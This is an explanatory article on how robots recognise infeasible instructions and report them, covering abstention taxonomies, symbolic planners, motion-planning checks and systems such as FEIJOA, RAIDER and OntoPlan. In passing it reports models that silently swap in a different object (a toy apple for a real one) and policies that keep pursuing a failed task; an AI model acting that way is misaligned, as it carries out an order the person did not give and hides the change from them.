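# How robots recognise before acting that a task cannot be done, and what they say about it

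## What it means for a task to be infeasible for a robot

An instruction is infeasible when a particular robot cannot carry it out as stated in the present situation, whatever plan it chooses. Robots that take orders in everyday language receive such instructions because people misremember where things are, misjudge how far an arm can reach and leave out details that seem obvious to them. Researchers in robot planning, machine learning and human-robot interaction study how a robot can recognise an infeasible instruction before it moves and what it should then tell the person.

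Two figures give a rough idea of how common these problems are. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed 50 people videos of indoor scenes and had them write questions for a robot. Of the 500 questions, 32.4% lacked context the robot would need to answer them. The share may well differ for household commands, which the study didn't collect. In *VLN-NF*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite an older psychological finding that people misremember where an item is about one time in seven.

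### One mug, five situations

Suppose a household robot is told to bring the blue mug from a shelf. The shelf is 1.6 m high, and the robot's arm reaches 1.2 m. A green mug is on the counter, within reach. Most adults could get the blue mug down in seconds, but the task is impossible for this robot because the shelf is too high for its arm. A taller robot would not have this problem.

Small changes to the order or the scene produce quite different problems. If the order is to bring the mug and also leave it on the shelf, the task is impossible for anyone. If the mug is in a dishwasher that stays locked until the cycle ends, the task is impossible now but possible after a change, here a forty-minute wait. The mug on the high shelf partly belongs in this category too, since the robot can bring it once somebody has set it on the counter. If the shelf is instead 1.1 m high and crowded with wine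 glasses, the task is possible but likely to fail. If two blue mugs are on the counter, one of them full of somebody's tea, the robot can bring either, but the order is ambiguous.

*ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) defines impossibility formally. It describes a task by three sets of conditions: what the instruction requires, the relevant facts of the starting scene, and the physical constraints. The task is in conflict when no feasible execution satisfies all the conditions together. In the mug example, the instruction requires the mug to be in the person's hand, the scene puts it at 1.6 m, and the arm reaches only 1.2 m. Any two of these conditions can hold together, but not all three.

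The risk of failure is separate from infeasibility. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), a paper on AI agents in general, treats feasibility as a yes-or-no fact fixed by the task and its environment, while success also depends on the agent. An agent can therefore be right to attempt a feasible task and still fail at it. For a robot, the body must also count as fixed. The length of its arm determines whether the task is feasible, while the steadiness of its grip affects only the chance of success. In practice, the robot may not know whether a task is feasible. If the shelf is at 1.19 m, close to the limit of the robot's reach, and the camera misjudges heights by 3 cm, the robot can only estimate the probability that the shelf is within reach.

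*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) distinguishes infeasible instructions from clear, ambiguous and unsafe ones. An infeasible instruction needs an object, a location or a capability that the robot lacks. A clear one is feasible and permitted, and has only one admissible reading, while an ambiguous one has several that lead to different actions. An unsafe one breaks a safety rule when taken literally, or comes from somebody without the authority to give it. An instruction that is both unsafe and infeasible counts as unsafe. This matters in practice because someone may remove the obstacle that the robot reports. Suppose the blue mug holds hot tea and the robot is told to take it to a toddler. If the robot objects only that the shelf is too high, a helpful adult may lift the mug down.

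### Planners, policies and preconditions

How a robot can recognise an obstacle depends on how its software works. A planner turns a goal, such as fetching a mug, into a sequence of actions: drive to the shelf, raise the arm, grasp the mug, drive back, hand it over. A policy is a rule, usually learned from examples, that maps what the robot senses to its next movement. When the plan reaches the grasp, the policy controls how the fingers close around the mug.

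In one long-established kind of planner, engineers list each action's preconditions, which must hold before the action can start. Frasca and Scheutz (2022), in *A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance*, use the example of a robot that picks up a caddy: its gripper must be empty and the caddy must be within reach. If the robot has to pick up the blue mug instead, the second condition is false, and the planner can establish this before the robot moves. Frasca and Scheutz also list operating conditions, which must hold while the action runs. When a robot pours from a cup, the cup needs to be full only at the start, but the robot must keep hold of it the whole time.

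Many newer robots plan with a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text. Given a camera picture and an order, the model writes a plan. Nobody has to write down preconditions for it. Its inferences about shelves and arms come from its training data and any description of the robot in its prompt.

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction too, but it outputs robot movements, so it is a learned policy. The two kinds of model often work together. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes the Google DeepMind model of that name as a "high-level brain" that talks with people, plans tasks in several steps and leaves the movement to a vision-language-action model. In one demonstration, Gemini Robotics ER 2 directs Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to fetch a snack. This split affects what a robot can say, because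 a planner that produces text can state that the shelf is too high, while a policy that outputs only movement can at most hold still.

### Eight reasons to hold back

A robot abstains when it withholds action on an instruction and instead asks a question, declines or states uncertainty. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) divide the situations that call for abstention into eight categories, which they use in a benchmark called RoboAbstention. The examples below are theirs.

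| Category | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing referent | "Give me the rubber duck", with no duck in view | Decline and say that no duck is in view; offer something similar if there is anything |
| Ambiguous referent | "Move the wooden block to the edge of the table", with several different blocks | Ask which block |
| Underspecified intent | "Move that over there", with no gesture or earlier conversation | Ask which object, and where to |
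| Subjective intent | "Hand me my favorite drink", with several drinks in view | Ask which drink |
| Physical infeasibility | "Put the keyboard inside the cup" | Decline and say that it does not fit; offer to put it beside the cup |
| Missing capability | "Does the orange smell bad?", to a robot that cannot smell | Decline and give the reason; offer to bring the orange over |
| Contradictory instructions | "Give me the red wooden block without touching it" | Decline and name the clash; ask which requirement can go |
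| False premise | "Turn off the monitor", when it is already off | Say that it is already off |

A robot should ask for clarification if that could make the task executable, and otherwise decline. Yeke and colleagues put this test in one of their prompts, and their model replies follow it. The replies to ambiguous, underspecified and subjective orders ask for the missing detail, and the others decline with a one-sentence reason. None proposes an alternative. Frasca and Scheutz mention that option, along with warning the person and asking for help, and the table adds an alternative where the scene contains one.

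When the mug is on the high shelf, asking "Which mug do you mean?" doesn't help, because no answer would let the robot reach that shelf. A bare refusal is not much better. If the robot says that the shelf is at 1.6 m and that it reaches 1.2 m, the person can take the mug down. If it also mentions the green mug, it may save them both another exchange. The robot should offer the green mug rather than just bring it, since the person may want the blue one because it is theirs or because it is larger. A robot that silently brings the green one has carried out a different order. Models do make this kind of swap. In the tests by Yeke and colleagues, one model planned to hand over a toy apple when it could not identify a real one.

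The high shelf is a case of missing capability, which is defined to include limits of movement as well as of sensing. The benchmark barely tests limits of movement, however. The rules that generate its instructions cover senses the robot lacks, such as smell or hearing, and objects too large for their container, and only 50 of the 6,069 instructions involve physical infeasibility. The best of six models held back on 39.0% of the instructions, but this is weak evidence of how models handle limits of reach.

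Yeke and colleagues state that their list is not exhaustive, and other lists contain cases that fit it badly. Hou and colleagues include false spatial relations, as when an instruction mentions the mug to the left of the kettle but the only mug is to the right. Wu and colleagues include information the robot has no means of obtaining, such as who put a vase on the table. The meaning of "false premise" also varies. In RoboAbstention it covers only cases where the state the person wants already holds, whereas Su and colleagues apply it when an object is not where the instruction places it. In the broader and more useful sense, a false premise is any false assumption in an instruction.

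### Borderline cases

RoboAbstention counts an object as missing if it is absent from one still image, though the object may simply be in the next room. This rule is fair for a test with photographs but poor for a robot that can turn its head. The benchmark's grading instructions count a reply as abstention if the robot sees no mug and would first scan the area for one. Yet its list of failures includes a model that would scan the desk for a missing note and then pick it up once found. The difference seems to be that the second reply commits the robot to picking up the note before anything shows that the note exists. That distinction is slight, because in a real kitchen the robot would sensibly start by looking around in both cases.

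Su and colleagues require their simulated robot to go to the room named in the instruction and look around before reporting that an object is not there, because a single viewpoint cannot establish absence. Under their definition of a reasonable search, a robot given a landmark, such as "beside the chair", need only check the places from which it could see that spot. Without a landmark, it should sweep the room until the objects there have come into view. The verdict applies only to the named room, since a plate missing from the kitchen may be in the lounge or the car. "Bring the blue mug from the kitchen" can therefore be infeasible even when "bring the blue mug" is feasible, and a robot that has searched only the kitchen should say "I didn't find it in the kitchen" rather than "there is no blue mug".

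Researchers also disagree about when a choice between objects is a real ambiguity. RoboAbstention expects a robot to hold back if somebody says "pick up the red bowl" and there are two red bowls. Derner left choices between interchangeable pieces of tableware out of his ambiguous test cases, reasoning that a sensible assistant would pick one and act. His view fits the definition better, since two readings matter only if they lead to actions that differ in a way the person cares about. But the robot cannot always tell whether they do, for example when one of two identical blue mugs belongs to a guest with a cold.

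When a robot is told to switch off a lamp that is already off, nothing blocks the goal, because it has already been met. The robot would in a sense comply by doing nothing, but it should still say that the lamp is off, as the person may have meant a different one.

### Why timing matters

If the robot notices at the start that the shelf is too high, it can say so in one sentence, but if it only notices at the shelf, it has already put down its laundry, crossed the flat and raised its arm among the glasses. Failing midway can also leave the scene worse than before. A robot that loses its grip while pouring tea cannot just start again, because the tea is on the floor and the cup is no longer full, which was a precondition for pouring.

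Learned policies are a particular concern. Hou and colleagues point out that a vision-language-action model may keep pursuing a task after its premise has become false, which can damage objects or violate safety constraints. They found that such models often moved towards the original target even when they failed at the impossible task. A score that counts only completed tasks would be the same for a robot that keeps reaching into the air below the shelf until time runs out and for one that declines to fetch the mug.

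A robot cannot detect every blocker before it acts. *Agentic Self-Awareness* separates blockers that show in the task description or the starting state from what it calls traps, where the input looks usable and the blocker appears only during execution. The height of the shelf is the first kind of blocker, while a cupboard door that turns out to be stuck when the robot pulls it is a trap. The best the robot can do with a trap is stop when it discovers the problem and say what is in the way.

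To catch problems that can be detected before it acts, the robot first checks whether any plan could satisfy the order, given its body and the scene. If one could, it estimates how well the attempt is likely to go, then decides whether to act, ask or decline. If it asks, it must choose a question whose answer will change what it does, and then use that answer. If it declines, it explains the obstacle and offers an alternative where there is one. If it goes ahead with a risky task, it tells the person what to expect. Finally, its makers have to test whether it does all this well. Google DeepMind (2026) announced a benchmark for its newest robot models that covers part of this process by testing whether a model can predict that a task is possible and request human help when uncertain. Such tests need feasible orders as well as infeasible ones, because a robot that refused every order would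 handle all the infeasible ones correctly.

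## Checking the task against an explicit model of the robot's actions

A symbolic planner works from hand-written preconditions and a list of what each action changes. It uses short statements about the world, such as "the blue mug is on the shelf", rather than camera images.

Hoffmann and Nebel (2011) set out the usual definitions in *The FF Planning System*. A state is a finite set of statements that hold at one moment. An action *o* has preconditions, an add list of statements it makes true and a delete list of statements it makes false. The robot can apply the action in a state *S* only if *S* contains every precondition. The next state is then (*S* ∪ add(*o*)) \ del(*o*), the old statements plus the added ones, minus the deleted ones. A task consists of the available actions, an initial state and a set of goal statements. A plan is a sequence of applicable actions that ends in a state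 containing all the goal statements.

### The mug task written out

Suppose the robot starts beside the person, who is sitting on the sofa. The initial state contains five statements: robot at sofa, hand empty, blue mug on shelf, green mug on counter, counter within reach. The goal is one statement, "person has blue mug". Four kinds of action are enough to model this example.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
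|---|---|---|---|
| Drive from A to B | Robot at A | Robot at B | Robot at A |
| Pick up mug M at A | Robot at A; M on A; hand empty; A within reach | Robot holds M | M on A; hand empty |
| Put down mug M at A | Robot at A; robot holds M; A within reach | M on A; hand empty | Robot holds M |
| Hand over mug M | Robot at sofa; robot holds M | Person has M; hand empty | Robot holds M |

"Shelf within reach" is missing from the initial state, because the shelf is too high for the arm. For the green mug, a planner would quickly find a plan: drive to the counter, pick up the mug, drive to the sofa, hand it over. For the blue mug there is no plan, as one can see by working backwards from the goal:

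1. Only handing over the blue mug adds "person has blue mug", so any plan must include that action, and the robot must be holding the mug when it starts.
2. Only picking up the blue mug adds "robot holds blue mug", so the plan must include a first time that the robot picks it up.
3. Until then the mug is still on the shelf, because the robot would have to hold it to put it anywhere else.
4. Picking it up from the shelf requires "shelf within reach", which is false at the start and which no action adds.

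These four steps rule out plans of every length without trying any of them. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) shows how a planner can write down such an argument so that an independent program can check it. The certificates rest on an invariant, a property that is true in the initial state, stays true after every action and is false in every goal state. For the mug, a suitable invariant is "the blue mug is on the shelf and nowhere else, and the shelf is out of reach". This stays true when the robot drives or moves the green mug, and the robot cannot start any action on the blue mug. The goal contradicts the invariant, so the robot can never reach it.

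### Failed searches and proofs

A planner's failure to find a plan does not always prove that the task is impossible. Hoffmann and Nebel's planner, FF, begins with a fast search that repeatedly looks for the nearest state that seems closer to the goal, commits to the actions leading there and never backtracks. It can therefore reach a dead end, a state from which no actions lead to the goal, even if the task has a solution. For example, a robot with little battery charge might use it up on the nearer of two errands and be unable to do the other. When the fast search fails, FF starts again with a complete search, which can backtrack. If this search covers every reachable state without finding the goal, the task is unsolvable. That may take far too long, because planning is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a method that solves every problem in that class quickly.

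It is also harder to check a claim that a task cannot be done than a claim that it can. A plan is evidence that a task can be done, because a checker can go through its steps one by one, as Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) point out in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*. Evidence that no plan exists can grow exponentially with the size of the task. Their system, which handles tasks with durations and quantities such as battery levels, reports "unsolvable" only if a certificate that no plan exists passes a checker with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Users still have to trust some unverified parts of the system, including the code that reads the task description.

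They compared their system with five unverified ones on 397 unsolvable benchmark tasks, with half an hour and 48 GiB of memory for each run. Theirs proved 75 of the tasks unsolvable. The best of the others proved 146, which left 63% undecided. The mug task is much smaller than these benchmarks, but a robot's software still needs a third answer, "undecided", besides "possible" and "impossible". Simple checks can still settle many cases. In 368 of the tasks, robots carry pallets on a limited battery, and a planner called OPTIC settled 101 of these before searching, by calculating that no robot had enough charge to move.

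### A cheap test that ignores negative effects

One quick test for impossibility is to empty every action's delete list. In this relaxed task, a robot that drives to the counter is then at the counter and still at the sofa, and a hand that picks up a mug stays empty. Since nothing ever becomes false, the planner can simply collect everything that could become true, layer by layer. For the mug task, the layers are:

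| Layer | New statements |
|---|---|
| 0 | The initial state |
| 1 | Robot at shelf; robot at counter |
| 2 | Robot holds green mug |
| 3 | Person has green mug |
| 4 | None |

*The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) explains that once two consecutive layers are identical, all later ones will be too. "Person has blue mug" has not appeared by then, so it never will. The real task is therefore unsolvable as well, because any plan for it would also work in the relaxed task, where no action can remove something that a later action needs. This holds as long as preconditions and goals only require statements to be true, as they do here. Hoffmann and Nebel prove that the relaxed task can be solved in polynomial time, so the test stays manageable for large tasks.

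Passing the test does not show that a task is possible. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) gives the example of fuel, which a relaxed plan never uses up. An order that needs three trips would pass even if the robot had charge for only one. The test also misses some contradictions. If the shelf were low enough for the robot to reach, "bring me the blue mug and leave it on the shelf" would pass, because in the relaxed task the mug still counts as on the shelf after the robot takes it.

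### Reach, grasp, collisions and a place to stand

Whether a shelf is "within reach" depends on a good deal of geometry. *PDDLStream* (Garrett, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2018) spells this out. Its pick-up action requires that the gripper can hold a given object at a given position, with a given grasp and a given configuration of the robot (the position of its base and the angles of its joints). Driving and arm movements require a path that respects the joint limits and avoids collisions. Separate programs supply these facts to the planner. An inverse kinematics solver looks for joint angles that put the hand in a given place, a motion planner proposes a path, and a collision checker tests it.

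A plan can seem sound and still be geometrically impossible. *Integrated Task and Motion Planning* (Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that has to put a pot on a stove burner. Picking up the pot and setting it down seems to be enough, but if a kettle occupies the burner, no position for the pot will work. This failed check rules out the plan but not the task, because the robot can move the kettle first. In the same way, a robot that can't reach the blue mug past the wine glasses on a low shelf may be able to move the glasses.

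Some geometric obstacles do rule out the task. With the blue mug on the high shelf, no base position, grasp or path will raise the gripper far enough. Payload limits can rule out a task too. An arm that can lift only 2 kg cannot lift a 5 kg pot along any path, but to check this the robot needs the pot's weight, which an ordinary camera cannot measure. Like the relaxed task, these checks leave out most of the requirements and show that even the remaining ones cannot be met.

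Proving that obstacles block every path is much harder. Many motion planners try random configurations and connect those that are free of collisions. The longer such a planner runs, the less likely it is to miss a path that exists, but a planner that has found no path by its time limit may just need more time. *WRAP* (2026), a planner for teams of robots that assemble objects, therefore never marks an option as infeasible just because a solver found no solution. It puts the option in a queue and tries again later with more effort.

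For simple arms, it is possible to prove that no path to the goal exists. Rath, Jindal and Thomas (2026), in *Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning*, trace the boundaries of the obstacles in the space of joint angles and check whether they separate the start from the goal. If they do, no path exists, and the method can also identify the obstacles responsible, which helps explain the problem. It took 3 to 7 seconds for arms with four joints and 82 to 261 seconds for arms with five, but ran out of memory at six, and many robot arms have six or seven. If the resolution is too coarse, the method can also miss a narrow gap and wrongly report that the task is infeasible. For their tests, Rath and colleagues assumed a scene was infeasible if an ordinary planner had found no path in 30 minutes.

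A robot on wheels or legs can also move its base, so a failed reach check from one position does not show that the object is out of reach from every position. The inspection robot in *Language-Guided Grasping under Partial Observation for Mobile Manipulation in Field Inspection* (2026) drives to a better spot before moving its arm if it can't reach the grasp from where it stands. To choose where to stand, robots can use a reachability map, which divides the space around the arm into small cubes and gives the share of hand orientations that the arm can achieve in each one. An inverse map starts from the object and gives suitable positions for the base.

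Maps computed in advance usually leave out furniture and are inaccurate near it. *HERON* (Dupoiron, Michaud and Roberge, 2026) reports that an exact map that includes obstacles takes about 90 minutes to compute at a resolution of 2 cm, while a neural network can predict the map in about 115 milliseconds. 95% of the predicted scores are within three steps of the exact value on a 51-step scale. The predictions are least accurate at the edge of the arm's range, which is where a shelf at 1.19 m would be. A robot could use such a map to pick promising positions and then check each one exactly.

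### FEIJOA: refusing to drive

*FEIJOA* (Agarwal, Curtis and colleagues, 2026) combines checks of this kind with a language model. The language model interprets the order and chooses among tools that include navigating, picking up, placing, asking a human and declaring failure. Conventional software around it decides whether a physical action may start. When the model calls the navigation tool for an object, the software samples places where the robot could stand facing it. It keeps those where the robot would not overlap an obstacle and could reach the object, ranks them by how easily the robot could reach and how far it would have to travel, and plans a route to the best one. If no place passes, or if there is no route, the tool does not move the robot and returns the reason.

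One experiment closely resembles the mug problem. The robot had to fetch a teddy bear from a room with three, two of them out of reach behind obstacles or high on a shelf. It succeeded in all five trials with the check and in one of five without it. When the tool rejected a command to drive to an unreachable bear, the language model chose another, which was acceptable because any teddy bear would do.

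Agarwal and colleagues also ran 50 trials on Spot with household and office tasks, such as clearing a table and recycling cans. The robot completed 35, and in 17 of these it had to recover from a failed tool call or an action that had not worked. It completed 81% of the tasks that needed one or two physical skills, not counting navigation, and 62% of those that needed six or more. Of the 15 failures, 13 were due to the robot's physical skills and two to misidentified objects or faulty reasoning.

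These results count completed tasks, so they don't show how often the refusals were right. Some could be wrong, because the software samples a limited number of places to stand and may miss a narrow one that would work. FEIJOA also assumes that only the robot changes the room. If somebody has moved a chair since the robot scanned the kitchen, the robot's map may still show it blocking the way.

### The Law of Task-Achieving Body Motion

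Standing in the right place is only part of opening an oven, since the hand also has to follow the door as it swings down. Huerkamp, Dech and Beetz (2026), in *The Law of Task-Achieving Body Motion*, set out formal conditions for a whole movement. Slightly shortened, their law is:

*SatisfiesRequest*(Π, *G*) ∧ *Causes*(τ, *G*, Φ) ∧ *CanPerform*(*R*, τ) ⇒ *CanAchieve*(*R*, *E*, Π, τ)

Here Π is the task, τ a proposed motion, *G* the state of the world afterwards, Φ a model of the physics, *R* the robot and *E* its surroundings. *SatisfiesRequest* means the final state is what the person asked for. *Causes* means that, according to the physics model, the motion produces that state. *CanPerform* means the robot can make the motion within its joint limits and without hitting itself. The physics model's makers specify the range of values for which they trust it, and the system abstains outside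 that range.

Huerkamp and colleagues applied the law to doors and drawers in two kitchens. They counted a container as open when its joint had reached at least 90% of its range. The software computed the path the handle would have to follow, and a motion planner looked for a way to make each of the robot's grippers follow it. The table shows how many containers each robot could open according to the model.

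| Robot | Kitchen A, 27 containers | Kitchen B, 17 containers |
|---|---|---|
| PR2 (two arms with seven joints each) | 22 | 16 |
| TIAGo++ (similar but smaller) | 22 | 16 |
| Stretch (one arm that extends in a straight line) | 19 | 15 |

The oven is one container that the PR2 could open and the Stretch could not. Its door opens downwards, and the Stretch's arm cannot follow that motion because it extends along only one axis.

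The numbers come from the model, not from real robots opening doors. The test modelled only how rigid parts move, so a drawer too heavy for the arm would have passed. A negative result is also less conclusive than a positive one, because the law covers only whether a particular motion will achieve the task, and another motion might still succeed. Huerkamp and colleagues acknowledge that a different motion planner might find a solution where theirs did not.

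### When the model is wrong

Even a flawless proof applies only to the model, which never matches the kitchen completely. The planner will classify some impossible tasks as possible if the engineers forget a precondition, and some possible tasks as impossible if they forget an action, such as pushing the glasses aside.

Some preconditions will always be forgotten, because nobody can list every condition an action needs to have its intended effect. Researchers call this the qualification problem. The computer scientist John McCarthy used the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and the right fit for each other, and however long the list gets, anybody can think of something to add. Picking up a mug requires, among other things, that it isn't stuck to the shelf, that its handle isn't cracked, and that it isn't too hot or slippery for the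 gripper. A longer list also gives the robot more conditions to check. This is one reason researchers also use learned models to judge feasibility.

Huerkamp and colleagues illustrate a false "possible" with a cupboard door that somebody has glued shut. The model contains a hinge that turns freely, the handle's path is within the robot's reach, and all three conditions of the law hold. The engineers could have added a precondition "door not glued", but the robot would then need a way to check for glue, and the precondition would not cover a door that was nailed shut.

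Planners can also go wrong when information is missing. PDDLStream, like many planning systems, makes the closed-world assumption that any statement not in the state is false. This means nobody has to list all the places where the mug is not. But if the robot has never looked inside the dishwasher, the planner will treat the dishwasher as containing no blue mug. Under an open-world assumption, a missing statement is unknown, so the robot can plan to open the dishwasher and look.

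A robot can wrongly report that a task is impossible because its initial state is out of date. Suppose the robot scanned the kitchen in the morning, when the blue mug was on the high shelf, and the person's daughter has since moved it to the counter, within easy reach. The initial state still contains "blue mug on shelf", and "blue mug on counter" is missing, so it counts as false. The four steps in the proof are still valid, but the relaxed task never reaches the goal, so the robot reports that it cannot bring the mug.

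A completely open world would not be practical either, because the robot could hardly ever rule anything out. There might always be another blue mug somewhere, or a ramp that would let the robot reach the shelf. A sensible compromise is to treat a statement as false only where the robot has recently checked. Su and colleagues similarly require the robot to search the room before reporting an object missing.

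Geometric facts need the same care. In PDDLStream, a missing statement about reach may mean only that the solver has not yet found suitable joint angles, so the planner keeps sampling. Garrett and colleagues prove that their algorithms will find a plan if one exists, but also that no algorithm can decide in every case whether one does. The search may never end on an impossible task, so the robot needs a time limit. When time runs out, it should report that it has found no way to do the task, not that there is none. It can be more definite about the mug at 1.6 m if it has just seen the mug there and knows the shelf's height and the length of its own arm.

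## Checking the task with language models and learned policies

A language model can propose preconditions that no engineer has written down. Given an order to put a mug in a coffee machine, it may add a check for a cup already inside, which a standard "put down" action would not cover. But the model cannot determine whether this particular machine has a cup in it, or how high a shelf is, unless somebody supplies the fact or the robot measures it.

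### RAIDER: listing what could go wrong

Izquierdo-Badiola, Rizzo and Alenyà (2025), in *RAIDER*, divide the work accordingly. A language model, GPT-4o, decides what to check, and perception tools do the checking. The tools report, for instance, how far away an object is, whether it is switched on and whether something is in front of it. The prompt describes the robot, which has one arm with a reach of 1.1 m, and sets out a procedure. With an extra tool that measures height, the robot in the mug example could follow it like this:

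1. Ground the instruction. The model links "the blue mug" to one particular object in view. If two objects fit, it skips to step 4 and reports an ambiguity.
2. Generate questions about what could prevent the action. Is the mug low enough to reach? Is anything in front of it? Is the hand empty? The model should ask only what the tools can answer.
3. Answer the questions. The model calls the tools, and the height tool returns 1.6 m. If an answer raises a new question, the model goes back to step 2.
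4. Name the issue. The model reports that the action is infeasible and adds a short explanation: the mug is at 1.6 m and the arm reaches 1.2 m.

A separate program monitors the exchange and warns the model if it calls a nonexistent tool or gives a verdict before the tools have returned their results. An early verdict suggests that the model has made up the results. The program issued warnings in 5.3% of test cases, and the model corrected itself in 86.8% of those.

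RAIDER uses "infeasible" loosely, for any action the robot cannot carry out without additional steps. Reaching a mug behind a wine glass counts as infeasible, so the robot still has to work out whether a longer plan would succeed.

Izquierdo-Badiola and colleagues tested the system on 260 cases in a simulated household. It named and correctly explained the issue in 88.8% of them, and took 4.5 seconds on average. The table compares it with two alternatives. In one, the language model receives a description of the whole scene instead of choosing what to check. In the other, the language model still chooses what to check, but a vision-language model, LLaVA-NeXT, answers its questions from the camera image.

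| Situation | RAIDER | Description of the whole scene | Answers from a vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No problem | 92.3% | 66.7% | 38.5% |
| Several objects match | 100% | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| Object too far away | 85.7% | 0% | 46.4% |
| Object obstructed | 75.0% | 58.3% | 8.3% |
| Object absent | 90.9% | 63.6% | 77.3% |
| Object in the wrong state, such as already off | 96.8% | 87.1% | 48.4% |
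| Wrong kind of object, such as one that does not open | 68.4% | 42.1% | 47.4% |
| Problem with the robot, such as a full hand | 85.2% | 40.7% | 63.0% |

The scene description left out distances, so the 0% for distant objects is not a fair comparison. The other rows suggest that a language model does better with a few relevant facts than with a long list. The pattern was the same when a language model had to plan a way round the problem. It produced a valid plan in 85.1% of cases when given only RAIDER's explanation, in 69.0% when also given the scene description, and in 36.8% when given the description alone.

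The last column matters most for real robots. RAIDER's tools drew on the simulator's records, so they had near-perfect information about which objects were present and their states. When LLaVA-NeXT had to answer from the image instead, the system noticed hardly any obstructions and avoided false alarms in only 38.5% of the problem-free cases. Current vision models are much better than LLaVA-NeXT, but RAIDER's main results still measure how well the language model reasons when its facts are right, and a robot relying on camera images will sometimes have them wrong.

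Even with good facts available, the model sometimes failed to check the one that mattered. These missed checks caused 47.4% of RAIDER's failures, for example when something blocked the object and the model didn't check for obstructions. In another 26.3%, the model had all the information it needed but drew the wrong conclusion, such as that the robot could pick up a chair. Removing the step that generates questions reduced correct explanations by 17.5%, mostly because the model missed more checks. The qualification problem therefore remains, because nothing guarantees that the model will check the right condition.

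RAIDER also leaves out most of the geometry. Its distance tool would give similar answers for a mug across the room and a mug on a very high shelf, although driving closer would solve only the first problem. Izquierdo-Badiola and colleagues assume that other software checks grasps and arm movements, and suggest adding such checks as tools. That would combine the two approaches well, because a language model is good at suggesting that reach might be a problem, which an inverse kinematics solver could then check.

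In a demonstration on a real robot, RAIDER ran before each step of a plan to bring a patient some medicine. It found that the medicine was out of reach, and the robot asked the person to move it closer. The robot in the mug example could make the same request.

CLARA, an older system published by Park, Lim and colleagues in 2023, made the decisions in a different order. It first scored how uncertain the language model was about a command, then sorted the uncertain commands into ambiguous and infeasible ones. The weakness of starting with uncertainty is that a model can be confident about an impossible command. "Bring me the blue mug" is clear if there is only one blue mug, and a model with no information about the shelf has little reason to be uncertain. RAIDER's questions about reach and obstructions do not depend on the model being uncertain first.

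### OntoPlan's ten infeasible tasks

A language model can also work alongside a symbolic planner. In *ONTOPLAN* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the language model interprets the order, looks up the relevant objects in a database of the building, and writes the goal in formal terms. A conventional planner then searches for actions that achieve the goal. If the language model cannot find what the order refers to, it can ask the person before planning starts.

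The researchers gave OntoPlan ten infeasible orders in a simulated house with three floors and 385 objects. It responded to nine with a question or a request for an alternative. When told to turn on a book, it planned to turn on a lamp instead. Two competing systems produced wrong or unusable plans, or no plan at all, but the test gave them no way to ask.

Some of the nine responses are very good. One order was to take a book upstairs without using the stairs, because a baby was on them. OntoPlan replied that the stairs were the only route and asked whether to go ahead anyway. When told to fetch five books from a room that had only three, it listed the three and offered to bring those. When asked to put the refrigerator inside the microwave, it pointed out the difference in size and asked what the person wanted to achieve.

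Three other responses fail to identify the real obstacle. When told to fetch a briefcase that did not exist, OntoPlan asked for its colour and size. It reported finding no laptops on the fourth floor, although the building has no fourth floor. When somebody wanted juice from a non-existent laundry room, it replied that the juice was already in the kitchen, which is useful but leaves the person thinking the laundry room exists. Six of the ten responses meet the stricter standard of identifying the real obstacle.

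Ten tasks are too few to estimate a success rate. Nine successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 60% and 98%, and Nam and colleagues say that they use these tasks to study behaviour rather than to support statistical claims. It is also unclear how often OntoPlan would ask needless questions. In the main test, on 150 feasible tasks, an automatic reply told it to stop asking and make reasonable assumptions. (On ambiguous orders, real answers from a person helped it a great deal.)

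OntoPlan also had the advantage of a database that listed every object in the house. A robot with this information can establish that there is no skateboard by checking the list. Most robots will not have such a list and will have to search the house.

### When only a search can show that an object is missing

VLN-NF, the navigation benchmark by Su and colleagues, tests this kind of search. Each instruction sends a simulated robot to a room to find an object, and in half of the instructions the object is not there. The robot moves between fixed viewpoints in 3D scans of real buildings, then reports either that it has found the object or that the object is not in the room.

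The researchers made the false instructions from an existing set of valid ones. A language model replaced the object in each with another that would be plausible in the room but was not on the list of objects there. "Pick up the kettle in the kitchen" might become "pick up the toaster in the kitchen". Since the list could be incomplete, a vision model then searched every view of the room for the new object. If it detected one, the language model had to choose something else. In a manual check of 5% of the pairs, fewer than 2% contained errors. Each false instruction has the same building, starting point and target room as the valid one it came from, so the robot cannot tell them apart by the route.

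Ordinary navigation software has no way to report a missing object. Su and colleagues found that adding "not found" to its list of actions and training it on examples of good searches can make the robot give up too early. A robot can learn to stop when the kettle it is looking for is in front of it, but a search for something absent has no such signal. In a kitchen without a toaster, the last view before "not found" looks much like the views before it. There are also many reasonable ways to search a room, so the robot soon strays from the routes in its training examples, and its errors build up.

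Their own system, ROAM, uses a trained navigation model to take the robot to the right room, where a language model chooses where to look next from descriptions of the views and the results of an object detector. The language model also receives an estimate of how far the robot could move in each direction before hitting something, which steers it towards large areas it has not yet searched. If the detector's confidence is high enough, the robot reports the object as found. It may report "not found" only after meeting a criterion for sufficient evidence, running out of places to go or using up its search budget.

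The benchmark's main score, REV-SPL, is meant to reward a thorough but efficient search. For each instruction, it multiplies four numbers:

reached the room (0 or 1) × decided correctly (0 or 1) × share of the room's objects seen × path ratio

The path ratio is the length of the robot's search or of a reference search, whichever is shorter, divided by the longer of the two. A robot that searches half or twice as far as the reference gets 0.5. If it also sees 80% of the objects and decides correctly, it scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The table gives averages for buildings not in the training data. DUET is a trained navigation model with "not found" added, and NavGPT uses a language model for the whole task.

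| System | Reached the room | Reached it and decided correctly | Objects seen | REV-SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NavGPT | 8.2% | 5.4% | 59.1% | 1.0% |
| DUET | 53.8% | 33.8% | 69.5% | 4.2% |
| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 58.6% | 37.6% | 82.1% | 6.1% |
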